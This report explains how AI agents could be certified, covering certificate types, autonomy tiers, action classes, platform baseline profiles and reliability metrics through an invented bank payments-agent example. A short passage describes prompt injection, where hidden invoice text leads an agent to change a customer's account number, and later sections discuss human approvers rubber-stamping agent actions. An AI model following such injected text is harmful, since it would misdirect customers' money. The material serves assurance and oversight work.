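# Certifying the Behaviour of AI Agents: What a Certificate Can Show and How Organisations Could Share It

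## Certificates for AI agents and the parties that use them

A behavioural certificate for an AI agent is a signed statement, based on tests, of how that agent behaves under stated conditions. It helps people who did not run the tests decide whether to rely on the agent. Regulators and buyers have long used such certificates for aircraft and medical equipment, but the practice has barely begun for AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author once headed the US national bank regulator, reports that no published standard yet lets a company state, in a form an outsider could test, what its agent may do, how independently, in what setting and with what safeguards.

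An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools and instructions so that it can take actions as well as produce text. A chatbot can explain why a bank transfer might have failed, while an agent with access to the bank's systems can look up the transfer, change the record and send the money again. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To count as an agent, a system had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps (in practice, using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions), be able to change something outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions across a range of tasks. The last property causes most of the difficulty for certification, because a tester cannot list in advance everything a user might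 ask for.

The example used throughout is invented and adapted from a case that Hsu and colleagues sketch. Bank A runs an agent that resolves failed payments. When a transfer bounces, the agent reads the rejection code, looks up the payment and the customer's record, works out the likely cause, such as a mistyped account number or a closed account, corrects the internal record and drafts a new payment. An employee approves the payment before any money moves. A certification body examines the agent at bank A and issues a certificate. The supplier then offers the same product to bank B, which has a different payment system and different approval rules, and to a hospital's billing office, where a failed payment may be a patient's declined card or an insurer's rejected claim. Bank B and the hospital must each decide how far to rely on the certificate issued at bank A.

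### Why a relying party knows less than the supplier

Bank B and the hospital are relying parties, meaning that they use the certificate to make a decision. An insurer pricing a policy or a supervisor examining a bank would also be a relying party. Any of them can watch a demonstration and read the sales material, but they cannot easily see how often the agent failed in the supplier's own tests or which faults nobody tested for.

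Public documents are of little help. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. The researchers read public material and ran no tests, so these figures measure disclosure, and a supplier that published no results may hold excellent ones in private. A large bank could perhaps obtain those results under a confidentiality agreement, but a hospital billing office probably could not.

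*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard economic model to AI, the "market for lemons" that George Akerlof described for used cars. Suppose that half of the payments agents on sale are worth 100 a month to bank B and the other half are worth 40, and that bank B cannot tell them apart. It will pay at most the average, 70, for either. If careful engineering and testing raise the cost of supplying the better agent to 80 a month, its supplier loses money on every sale and either leaves the market or stops being careful. Buyers are then left with agents worth 40. A certificate can undo this, but only if the supplier of the worse agent cannot get the same one, because otherwise bank B still cannot tell the agents apart.

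Papakonstantinou and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that publishing more would be enough. A company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and to anyone who might sue, which it could avoid by staying quiet. Buyers also have little reason to believe a disclosure that nobody has checked. The disclosure figures above are consistent with the first reason but do not prove it, because some of the developers of the 30 agents may have had no results to publish.

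The used-car comparison fails in one respect. The seller of a bad car usually knows that it is bad, whereas an agent's faults may be unknown to everyone. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot Breeze, a platform on which businesses assemble their own agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will run an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Both contribute to the working agent, but each sees only its own part. Bank A and its supplier are in much the same position, so a certificate cannot be based only on what the supplier already knows. Somebody must first test the agent as bank A actually runs it.

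### Declaration, audit, certification, accreditation

People use "certified", "audited" and "accredited" loosely, but how much a reader can rely on a document depends on which one applies. The usual definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not certify anyone (ISO, *Conformity assessment*). Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), distinguishes these activities largely by who carries them out.

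When the supplier of the payments agent states that its own product meets a requirement, it makes a *declaration*. If an outside consultant does the checking on the supplier's behalf and under its control, ISO still counts the work as the supplier's own. When bank B checks the agent because it wants to buy it, that is a second-party assessment, and ISO has no special word for a statement based on it. *Certification* is a statement by a third party, meaning an organisation that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

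In an *audit*, the auditor gathers information about something and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand, which the company under audit may fail to meet. *Testing* is narrower. The tester follows a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics, for example by giving the agent 500 failed payments and recording what it does with each. Neither activity produces a certificate until someone reviews the evidence, decides that it shows the requirements are met, and issues a statement saying so.

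In *accreditation*, an accreditation body attests that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. It does not examine the payments agent. The phrase "accredited agent" is therefore a confusion of terms, and a relying party who meets it should ask what the accreditation covers.

A developer trains the model behind the payments agent. A supplier adds tools and instructions and sells the result as a product. Bank A, the deployer, connects the product to its own records, sets the permissions and decides which steps need an employee's approval. A *deployment* is the agent as bank A runs it, with its specific model version, tools, permissions and controls. A tester runs cases against the deployment and gives the results to the certification body, which judges them against a standard and issues the certificate. Bank B then receives the certificate.

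One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, OpenAI builds both the model and the agent in ChatGPT Agent, and a certification body may do its own testing. More often, several organisations split the work. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, mostly in products built by other companies. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page concludes that no single organisation bears clear responsibility for the whole. Bank B, at the far end, has dealt with at most one or two of the parties whose work it depends on.

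### Six kinds of statement

A relying party may receive several genuine documents about the same agent that cover quite different things. The table gives example wording for six kinds of statement about bank A's payments agent, with an existing instrument for each.

| Subject | What the statement might be for the payments agent | Existing instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | This request came from bank A's payments agent | Signed web requests |
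| What it may do | Bank A has allowed it to read payment records and draft corrections | OAuth access tokens |
| How its maker is managed | The supplier has a working system for managing AI risks | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| How it behaved in tests | It drafted no payment to an unverified account in the test cases | Developer's system card |
| What contains it | Software blocks any attempt to release money without approval | Runtime checks, such as Singapore's SAFR model |
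| Who pays if it fails | A named party covers losses up to a stated sum | Certification body's liability cover |

**Identity.** ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents in the index that cryptographically signs its web requests. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. This is useful, particularly because six of the 30 agents send traffic that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser's. But a request to pay the wrong person can still carry a valid signature. An identity credential lets bank B work out whose agent made a mistake, but it doesn't show how often mistakes will happen.

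**Authority.** OAuth is a widely used protocol that lets an account owner give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program receives a token that determines what it can access. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks how far such methods can be applied to AI agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* lists OAuth among the candidate technologies. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses.

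A token determines what an agent can access, but not how it will use that access. An agent with permission to correct payment records can change the wrong one. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, text hidden in an invoice might lead the payments agent to change a customer's account number, even though the agent's identity and token are both valid. NIST (2026) asked for comment on controls against prompt injection, among other topics, which suggests that it does not regard credentials alone as enough.

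**Management.** An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the document a buyer is most likely to mistake for a behavioural certificate. ISO describes the standard as requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an organisation's AI management system. This system consists of the policies, objectives and processes a company uses to handle its AI work, including how it assesses risks and who answers for them. An auditor checks whether the company has such a system and follows it. If the auditor is satisfied, the company receives the certificate.

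ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for certification bodies, makes this limit explicit by requiring every such certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services (ISO, 2025). In an older parallel from food, European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* confirms that a company with a certified management system may not put the certification mark on its packaging. The example in the question is a can of tomatoes, where the mark could lead shoppers to believe that someone had checked the tomatoes themselves.

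Suppose the supplier of the payments agent holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and sells two agents. One resolves failed payments well, and the other misreads one rejection code in ten. The certificate is the same for both. It would also stay the same if the supplier changed the underlying model, provided the company followed its own change procedure. Hsu and colleagues call ISO/IEC 42001 the closest existing regime to something certifiable, but conclude that it does not certify the behaviour of any particular agent. Careful suppliers describe their certificates in similar terms. For example, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers that a third party has validated that the company is taking proactive steps to manage AI risks.

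The certificate probably has some value to bank B. A company that tracks incidents and reviews changes presumably ships fewer bad agents than one that does neither, although none of these documents measures how many fewer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who rated ten governance instruments, marked ISO/IEC 42001 as strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's life, but gave it nothing for impact or for usefulness as a signal to the market. They are campaigning for a different kind of certificate, so their ratings are likely to be somewhat harsh, but the pattern agrees with the standard's stated scope. ISO (2025) notes that an audit of the management system can also form one part of a wider scheme that certifies products under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which is closer to what bank B wants.

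**Behaviour in tests.** The nearest existing instrument is the system card. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers, among other things, made-up facts, dangerous cyber capabilities and attempts to talk the agent out of its rules. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what the agent did, but it has two gaps for a relying party. The developer wrote the card, so in ISO's terms it is a declaration, even if outsiders helped with individual tests. The developer also chose the test conditions, which did not include Bank A's payment records, permissions or approval rules.

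**Containment.** In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a reference model for checking an agent's actions at runtime. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, software checks the agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before an action goes ahead, and keeps a log that would reveal tampering. The worst outcome at bank A would be money leaving without approval, and such a check probably does more to prevent that than any number of tests. It does less to ensure the quality of the work the agent is allowed to do. If the agent drafts a payment to the wrong account and an employee approves it, no check has failed. Bank B also cannot see the limits from outside unless somebody describes them in a form it can examine.

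Under ISO/IEC 17000, a certificate does not by itself provide a guarantee in contract or in law. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to hold insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, but a note in the standard excludes product liability and limits the cover to damage from a breach of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001. If the payments agent sends a customer's rent to a stranger, that cover is not designed for the loss. Who pays depends on the contract between bank A and its supplier, or on separate insurance, and bank B cannot learn the terms of either from the certificate.

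A behavioural certificate is a third party's version of the statement about tests. It still needs the other statements. Unless an identity credential ties the certificate to the running agent, a supplier could show one agent's certificate and connect a different agent. The certificate should also list the permissions and containment as conditions, because the agent that passed at bank A did so with an employee checking its payments. The Agent Reliability Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose is one attempt to combine all of this in a single record.

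### Certification before language models

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces research on software certification to the late 1980s. An early procedure combined statistical testing on representative inputs with an estimate of the average time to failure. A later one, by Claes Wohlin and Per Runeson, had five steps: model how people use the software, derive a profile of that use, generate test cases from the profile, run them and collect the failures, and use the failures to certify the software's reliability and predict how reliable it will be. The method is sensible, and much current work on agents resembles it, but it depends on the second step, which requires someone to know what normal use looks like.

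Fisher and colleagues, writing about drones, driverless cars and household robots, doubted the assumptions behind existing practice. Regulators commonly assumed that a system faces a finite set of hazards, that experts can identify all of them beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. If so, each hazard can be dealt with in turn. But these assumptions may well fail in an open environment, and a system that learns while in use adds new hazards. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group (Fisher, Collins and colleagues), also cautioned against reading too much into the certificates that regulators issue. It described certification as a legal assessment, which establishes that a system counts as safe enough and that its risk is acceptable, but not that the system is safe.

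The 2020 paper divides an autonomous system into three layers: quick reactions, rules, and principles for situations that the rules do not cover. If engineers build the decision-making part out of explicit goals and beliefs, they can prove mathematically that it will respect a given property in every situation in their model, not only the ones they tried. But somebody has to write the property down first, which the paper recognises is hard. Aviation rules, for example, do not say that a pilot should behave professionally or avoid crashing on purpose, because everyone takes it for granted. The paper suggests starting from the licences that human pilots and doctors must earn, and asking what each licence tests and what it leaves unsaid. Even then, passing an exam may not show that software is competent, since it can memorise the answers without being able to apply them.

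This programme is hard to apply to language-model agents for two reasons. First, they receive their goals and rules as ordinary text, and what they do with that text depends on a trained network in which nobody can yet identify the explicit beliefs that a proof would need. Second, their tasks are vaguer. For example, "Resolve this failed payment" has no complete specification, and bank A buys the agent partly so that it doesn't have to write one.

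Parts of the job can still be specified. For example, the rule "Never release money without an employee's approval" is precise enough to enforce in software and to test. "Find the right cause of the failure" is too vague to enforce this way, and can only be tested by comparing each of the agent's decisions with what a competent clerk would have decided. A certificate for the payments agent will therefore have to combine firm prohibitions with results measured on a sample of work, and the two deserve different degrees of trust.

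Prohibitions alone would not be enough. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic controller that can prevent all collisions by grounding every aircraft. They concluded that a specification must include a minimum amount of traffic. Similarly, the payments agent could avoid ever sending money to the wrong account by passing every failed payment to an employee, but it would then be of no use to bank A.

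## What the certificate describes: a model, a product or a deployment

Suppose that bank A runs two copies of its payments agent, both with the same model, instructions and supplier's software. One copy's credentials only let it look up payment records, while the other's also let it release payments. If the read-only copy misreads a rejection code, a clerk gets a wrong explanation, but the same mistake by the other copy may send a customer's money to a stranger. A relying party therefore needs to know which copy the certification body tested. Whether the certificate can show this depends on whether the issuer certifies the model, the supplier's product or the deployment.

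A certificate for the model would be the cheapest to share, because a few models lie behind most agents and one evaluation could serve every product built on them. But it would be identical for the two copies at bank A. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, considers the model alone the wrong object of assurance, and MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, agreed in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026). Assurance needs to cover the model together with its tools, controls and workflow, in a defined context.

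A certificate for the product comes closer. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, propose rating a product separately for each task it supports, on a ladder from R0 to R5. At R0 there is only research evidence that the product may be able to do the task. At R1 it does the task correctly in usual circumstances, and at R2 it also stays within its supported tasks. At R3 it protects confidential information, leaves the user in control and copes with unusual circumstances, and testers can check these three requirements in parallel. At R4 it resists attack, and at R5 it behaves consistently and helpfully. Good tests for thousands of tasks would take immense effort, so the team plans to build a serious benchmark for a task only when research results suggest that some product is nearly ready, and to test the upper levels only after a product has passed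 the lower ones.

McGregor and colleagues present the ladder as a filter. Bank B could use it to cut a long list of payments agents to two or three, and then test those in its own systems. The bank would still need these tests because a buyer's settings can change the behaviour that the product showed in the benchmark. Part of R3, for example, is that the product asks for consent before any action with serious consequences. If a bank's administrator can switch that request off and does so, the bank is running a configuration that the benchmark didn't cover.

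The Agent Reliability Profile by Hsu and colleagues, from another MLCommons working group, makes claims about the deployment. They treat a product with read-only credentials in an isolated test environment and the same product with live credentials as two different risks. The supplier's evidence can go into the file and reduce how much the bank has to produce itself, but it cannot replace a claim about the deployment. This option is the most precise and the hardest to reuse, because bank A's Profile describes an arrangement that exists only at bank A.

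### The bounded claim

A Profile is a claim that an agent functions reliably within a stated operating boundary. For a deployment D, Hsu and colleagues write the boundary as

S(D) = (T, O, A+, A−, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A+ the permitted classes of action, A− the prohibited classes, and C the control envelope, meaning the safeguards around the agent. The issued Profile adds the evidence, the minimum results, the period of validity and the signatures. There is no overall score.

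Besides the model version, tools and credentials, the description of D has to include the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools), the environment in which everything runs, a named owner and when this configuration was in force. The two copies at bank A have different credentials, so they are two deployments and need two Profiles.

The autonomy tier combines how much the agent does with who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

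| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | Nobody, since a person does the task | Drafting a summary for an analyst |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's request | The person, throughout | Drafting one client email |
| T2 | Works through several steps, but a person approves every material action after seeing what it will affect | The person, throughout | Filling in a loan application, with a pause before each write to a system |
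| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a listed hazard appears | The person, after a handoff | Closing low-scoring trading alerts and escalating others |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approving or declining card payments in milliseconds |
| U | Unprofiled: the limits, the fallback or the permitted actions are unspecified | Undefined | None given |

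U is a finding, not a sixth degree of autonomy. An institution that finds an agent at U should fix the gap, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk.

A higher tier does not always mean more danger. At T3 the handoff is the weak point, because people who watch a competent machine become slow and inattentive. At T4 safety depends on whether the safe state limits the damage. Hsu and colleagues think a well-built T4 deployment may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable person ready to take over. The tier leaves out a lot, so the Profile lists six further facts beside it, including how sensitive the data is, how easily someone can reverse the agent's actions and how many people those actions affect.

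Even bank A's agent is hard to classify. An employee approves its payments, which suggests T2, but it corrects the customer's record without asking. The draft's examples of T2 agents differ on when an agent must pause. The loan agent pauses before every write to a system, whereas the coding agent opens pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by itself and waits only before the change goes in. The classification depends on whether correcting a record is a "material" action, which it probably should be when later payments will use the corrected account number. The working group plans to test first whether two institutions would classify the same deployment the same way.

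The operational design domain is the setting an agent is meant for: the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The term comes from automated driving, where a car may be safe only on a dry motorway. The working group lists 52 candidate use cases in finance, one of which, payment exceptions and wire repair, fits bank A's agent. Only the form of the description can be standard, so institutions have to write each domain themselves. The hospital's billing office would have an extra step, because the list covers only finance and experts in hospital billing would first have to write an equivalent.

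An agent should also recognise when a task is outside its domain, and then stop, refuse or pass the task on. If a customer asks the payments agent to dispute a card charge, the agent may have the tools to try, but nobody has tested it on that job.

For actions, the draft proposes twelve classes.

| Class | Example | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo |
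| A2 Analyse | Score a case | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest a decision on a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partially reversible |
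| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Extends the agent's own reach |

The order depends mainly on whether actions can be reversed but also on their consequences, which is presumably why blocking a card comes after writing to a customer. Considering actions alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. That ranking ignores leaks, and the draft sets aside data loss through security flaws. An agent that reads patients' bills can therefore do irreversible harm in class A1, and the note on data sensitivity beside the tier has to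 make up for this omission.

Bank A's agent would have A1, A2, A3 and A5 in its permitted set, with A7 and A9 explicitly prohibited. This matches the payments agent that Hsu and colleagues sketch. The copy that releases payments would have A9 in its permitted set. Listing prohibitions as well as permissions shows testers what to tempt the agent into doing.

The control envelope makes a given tier acceptable in a given domain. The draft lists 55 controls in six layers. Four layers apply to any agent: the model, its tools, the harness and the environment. At bank A, the model might have to cite the rejection code behind each diagnosis, the tools might cap the value of a draft payment, the harness would hold each payment for approval and log every tool call, and the environment would let staff roll back a bad correction. The other two layers cover the platforms on which staff build agents and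 the messages agents send each other. The Profile sets no minimum for controls. The bank and its regulators choose the controls, and the tests establish whether they exist and work.

### What would prove the claim false

Hsu and colleagues describe a way the claim on each axis can fail. The autonomy claim fails if the approval logs show that employees accept whatever the agent proposes. The domain claim fails if the agent carries on after leaving its domain. The action claim fails if the agent's credentials allow a class of action outside A+, even if the agent has never used it. The control claim fails if a safeguard appears in the documents but not in the running system.

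An assessor can check much of what is claimed about actions and controls by comparing documents with live permissions and settings. Testing the domain claim means running the agent on cases it should refuse. The autonomy claim is harder to check, because even an independent assessor needs approval logs from the actual deployment, which don't exist until it goes live. A T2 claim made before launch therefore depends on the settings, or at best on a rehearsal with staff who have not yet had time to get bored of reviewing approvals.

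All four claims could be true of an agent that is bad at its job. The draft counts performance as part of reliability, but catching poor performance depends on the test results and on floors, the minimum results an agent must meet however good its average is.

The draft's example of a coding agent shows how the parts fit together.

| Part of the claim | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2: carries out coding work in several steps and opens pull requests, while a person approves every merge to a protected branch and every deployment |
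| Domain | Certain internal services, with their code, tests, issue tracker and review rules |
| Permitted | Reading and drafting code, running tests, opening pull requests and commenting on them |
| Prohibited | Merging or deploying code, reading secrets such as passwords, and changing access controls, branch protection or the build pipeline |
| Controls | Human approval to merge, a repository token with the least access that will do, and full logging |
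| Floors | No attempt at a catastrophic action, no tool failure the agent cannot recover from, and reliable recognition of out-of-domain work |
| Outside the claim | Customer-facing systems, changes to access control or production deployment, and any looser controls |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change if that comes sooner |

The twelve classes are too coarse even here. Opening a pull request is an internal write, class A5, but the agent may take only selected actions in that class. Reading is class A1, which the claim permits, but the agent may not read secrets. A relying party that saw only the class numbers would overestimate what the agent may do in both cases. The floor for recognising out-of-domain work refers to a mandatory threshold, but the example gives no figure, and a lenient threshold would make the floor of little use.

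No field results exist yet. The next step in the September 2026 draft is to compile Profiles for real deployments, compare independent classifications and run the tests against live systems. One of the draft's open research questions is whether the claims that fail are the ones that precede real incidents.

### Autonomy certificates

An earlier proposal, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), would certify one property, autonomy, defined as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. Developers may require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let one that only does sums run all day unattended.

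Their five levels describe the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At L2 the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over at any time. At L3 the agent leads and consults the user for advice and preferences. At L4 the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. At L5 the user is an observer who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

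The numbers on this scale do not match those of Hsu and colleagues. Bank A's agent, which waits for approval of each payment, is roughly L4 on this scale but T2 on theirs. Their T4 means that nobody approves anything at the time. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an L4 certificate would not by itself show that a human looks at the payments.

An autonomy certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a set of arguments and evidence that the agent acts at a certain level and no higher. The autonomy case is based on the safety case, an argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The body would then run private tests and either issue the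 certificate or ask for changes to the agent or the case. Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

A change to the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate. If the supplier adds a tool that edits a database, the agent should ask permission in new situations, and nobody has checked that it does. The developer would then repeat the procedure, more quickly if the change was minor. Bank B's payment system is a different environment from bank A's, so the certificate would need renewal there too. This proposal therefore comes close to certifying deployments, even though the developer applies for the certificate and may know little about how each customer has set up the agent.

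Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" that sets an agent's level by how much help it needs. Testers choose a success rate, say 90%, and first run the agent without a user's help. If it reaches 90%, it is at L5. If not, a standby user begins to answer its requests for approval, then gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches 90%.

The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, whereas a relying party wants to know whether the agent will wait for that help. Suppose that an agent releases payments without asking anyone and gets 70% of them right. It fails the first round, and may reach 90% only once a user steps in with advice. The procedure would then place it at around L3, although nothing stops it from acting alone. The autonomy case would need separate evidence, for example from a test that withholds approval and checks that no payment leaves. The paper offers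 the method as an early idea and reports no trial of it.

### When the approver accepts everything

Both schemes depend on how people respond when the agent asks for approval. If bank A's employee clicks "approve" on every draft, the settings still require human approval, but the human is no longer a safeguard. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem at L4. Under Hsu and colleagues' definition, a deployment counts as T2 only if its logs show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit a proposal and sometimes reject one. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, it counts as T3, whatever its settings.

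Evidence from programming suggests that the problem is serious. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most requests are probably harmless. The company therefore had a research vendor run a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

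The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a bank employee would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with decades of research on automation. The same source also reports that users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan, which is more encouraging for bank A. People may review well enough when they have few decisions to make and each is worth thinking about.

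Approval logs become less informative as the agent improves. If an employee sees 200 drafts a day and 3% are wrong, a careful reviewer should reject about six, and a day without rejections looks suspicious. If only one draft in a thousand is wrong, a careful reviewer rejects about one every five days, and on most days the log looks the same as a careless colleague's. The "habituation test" in the Profile avoids this problem by planting harmless but incorrect proposals, stopping them before they take effect and counting how many the reviewer notices. The Anthropic study has much the same design. A bank that ran such a test on its own staff would need rules about how it could use the results, and Hsu and colleagues mention labour protections and safeguards against punitive use.

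Even T3 may be too generous for such a deployment. An agent at T3 is supposed to recognise its own uncertainty and call for help. Bank A's agent sends every draft for approval in the same way, with no trigger for doubtful ones. If the employee approving them is inattentive, the agent has neither a human fallback nor the tested safe state of T4, which looks more like U. The action class is arguably wrong too, because if every draft goes through, the agent is in effect moving funds, although officially it only drafts payments.

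Regulators do not seem to have settled on how much to rely on approval. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. In October, the FSB wanted firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible, and such triggers are closer to T3 than to approval of every step. Bank A, for example, might ask an employee to approve only large payments or changed account numbers, and check the rest automatically. It would give up the T2 label, but the employee might actually read the requests.

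### Thousands of agents on one platform

The obvious objection to certifying deployments is the cost. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, Eliza. If one in a hundred of them ran their own agent, there would be 200 agents to certify. The certificates in the draft's worked examples are valid for a month at most, so those agents would need at least 2,400 assessments a year, plus repeats after any change. MLCommons itself told the FSB that efforts at standards and certification remain small, partly because of high start-up costs and partly because nobody knows whether regulators will recognise the results.

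The bank also cannot certify the platform as one large agent. Stripe, a payments company, has a platform that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and staff continuously create and change their own agents on it. Any single domain or list of actions broad enough to cover all of that would rule nothing out.

Hsu and colleagues propose a *Platform Baseline Profile*, which sets limits for every agent the platform hosts. No agent may exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a stated gate. Software, not only policy, prevents actions outside a stated set. No session can reach data outside its authorised context, and the platform keeps an unalterable record of what each session could do. To qualify, the platform also needs a closed, versioned register of tools and a map of which agents depend on which components. Testers would look for a counterexample, because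 the claim covers every session and a single exception would refute it.

A hosted agent inherits these limits from its platform. Suppose a clerk at bank A builds an agent in an afternoon to follow up failed direct debits. The agent's Profile refers to the platform's Profile for most of the controls and adds its own domain and actions. The platform can fill in most of these additions from its records. An independent assessor examines the platform once, and the bank pays for closer testing only of its riskier agents.

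This makes it practical to check that thousands of agents are contained, but not that they do their work well. A Platform Baseline Profile shows only that an agent cannot exceed its limits. The clerk's agent may chase customers who have already paid, and its automatically generated Profile would contain no test for this. The platform's result does not obscure this gap, because under the draft's rule a Profile's headline level of assurance is that of its weakest axis. Bank B would see that the platform had been tested but the agent had not.

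Inheritance also means that one defect in the platform voids every Profile that depends on it. If a tester finds a single session that reached another department's data, the platform's claim is false, and so is the claim of every agent that relies on it. This is correct in the sense that a faulty credential template would affect all the agents at once, and separate Profiles for each agent would have missed it. But a bank that has to suspend thousands of agents over one finding has a strong reason to decide that the finding was not a breach. The draft is also unclear about which Profiles an ordinary change invalidates. Under one passage, a platform update invalidates only the Profiles that directly depend on the changed part. Under another, any material change to the platform's foundations voids them all, so a bank that updates its platform every week could have no valid Profiles for much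 of the year. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge the concentration of risk, and say that nobody yet has a method for testing a platform's limits against hostile use across a large fleet of agents.

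## Measuring reliability by repetition, variation and fault type

Suppose a tester runs bank A's agent once on each of 100 failed payments, and it handles 95 correctly. Bank B cannot tell from this figure whether the agent always mishandles the same few kinds of payment or occasionally mishandles any kind. If the agent always misreads one rejection code, bank B can send payments with that code to a clerk, but if the errors are scattered, it cannot know which payments to send. The figure also doesn't show how the agent behaves when records arrive in a new format or the payment system stops answering, or how much damage the five errors did. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call mean success the least informative way to report reliability, for much the same reasons.

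### Success on every run

The usual measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k runs of the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work. If the agent succeeds on task t with probability p(t), and the runs are independent, then

pass^k = average over all tasks of p(t)^k

Agents with the same 95% average can have very different values of pass^8:

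| How the failures are spread | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 95% of the time | 95% | 66% |
| A tenth of tasks succeed half the time, the rest always | 95% | 90% |
| 5% of tasks always fail, the rest never | 95% | 95% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. With a 95% average, pass^8 cannot be lower than 66% or higher than 95%.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and calculates the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. Suppose the agent gets a payment right in five runs out of six. Of the 15 possible sets of four runs, five contain no failure, so pass^4 for this payment is 33%, compared with a single-run success rate of 83%.

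A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works. For the payment above, pass@4 is 100%, but that doesn't help bank A if it has no automatic way to tell the right draft from the wrong one.

Bank A would see about five errors per hundred payments in every row of the table, so a higher pass^8 does not mean fewer errors. It means the errors are more concentrated, which is usually but not always better. If the bank runs the agent twice on each payment and compares the drafts, it will catch many scattered errors, but it will miss a mistake the agent makes every time, because the two drafts will be identical.

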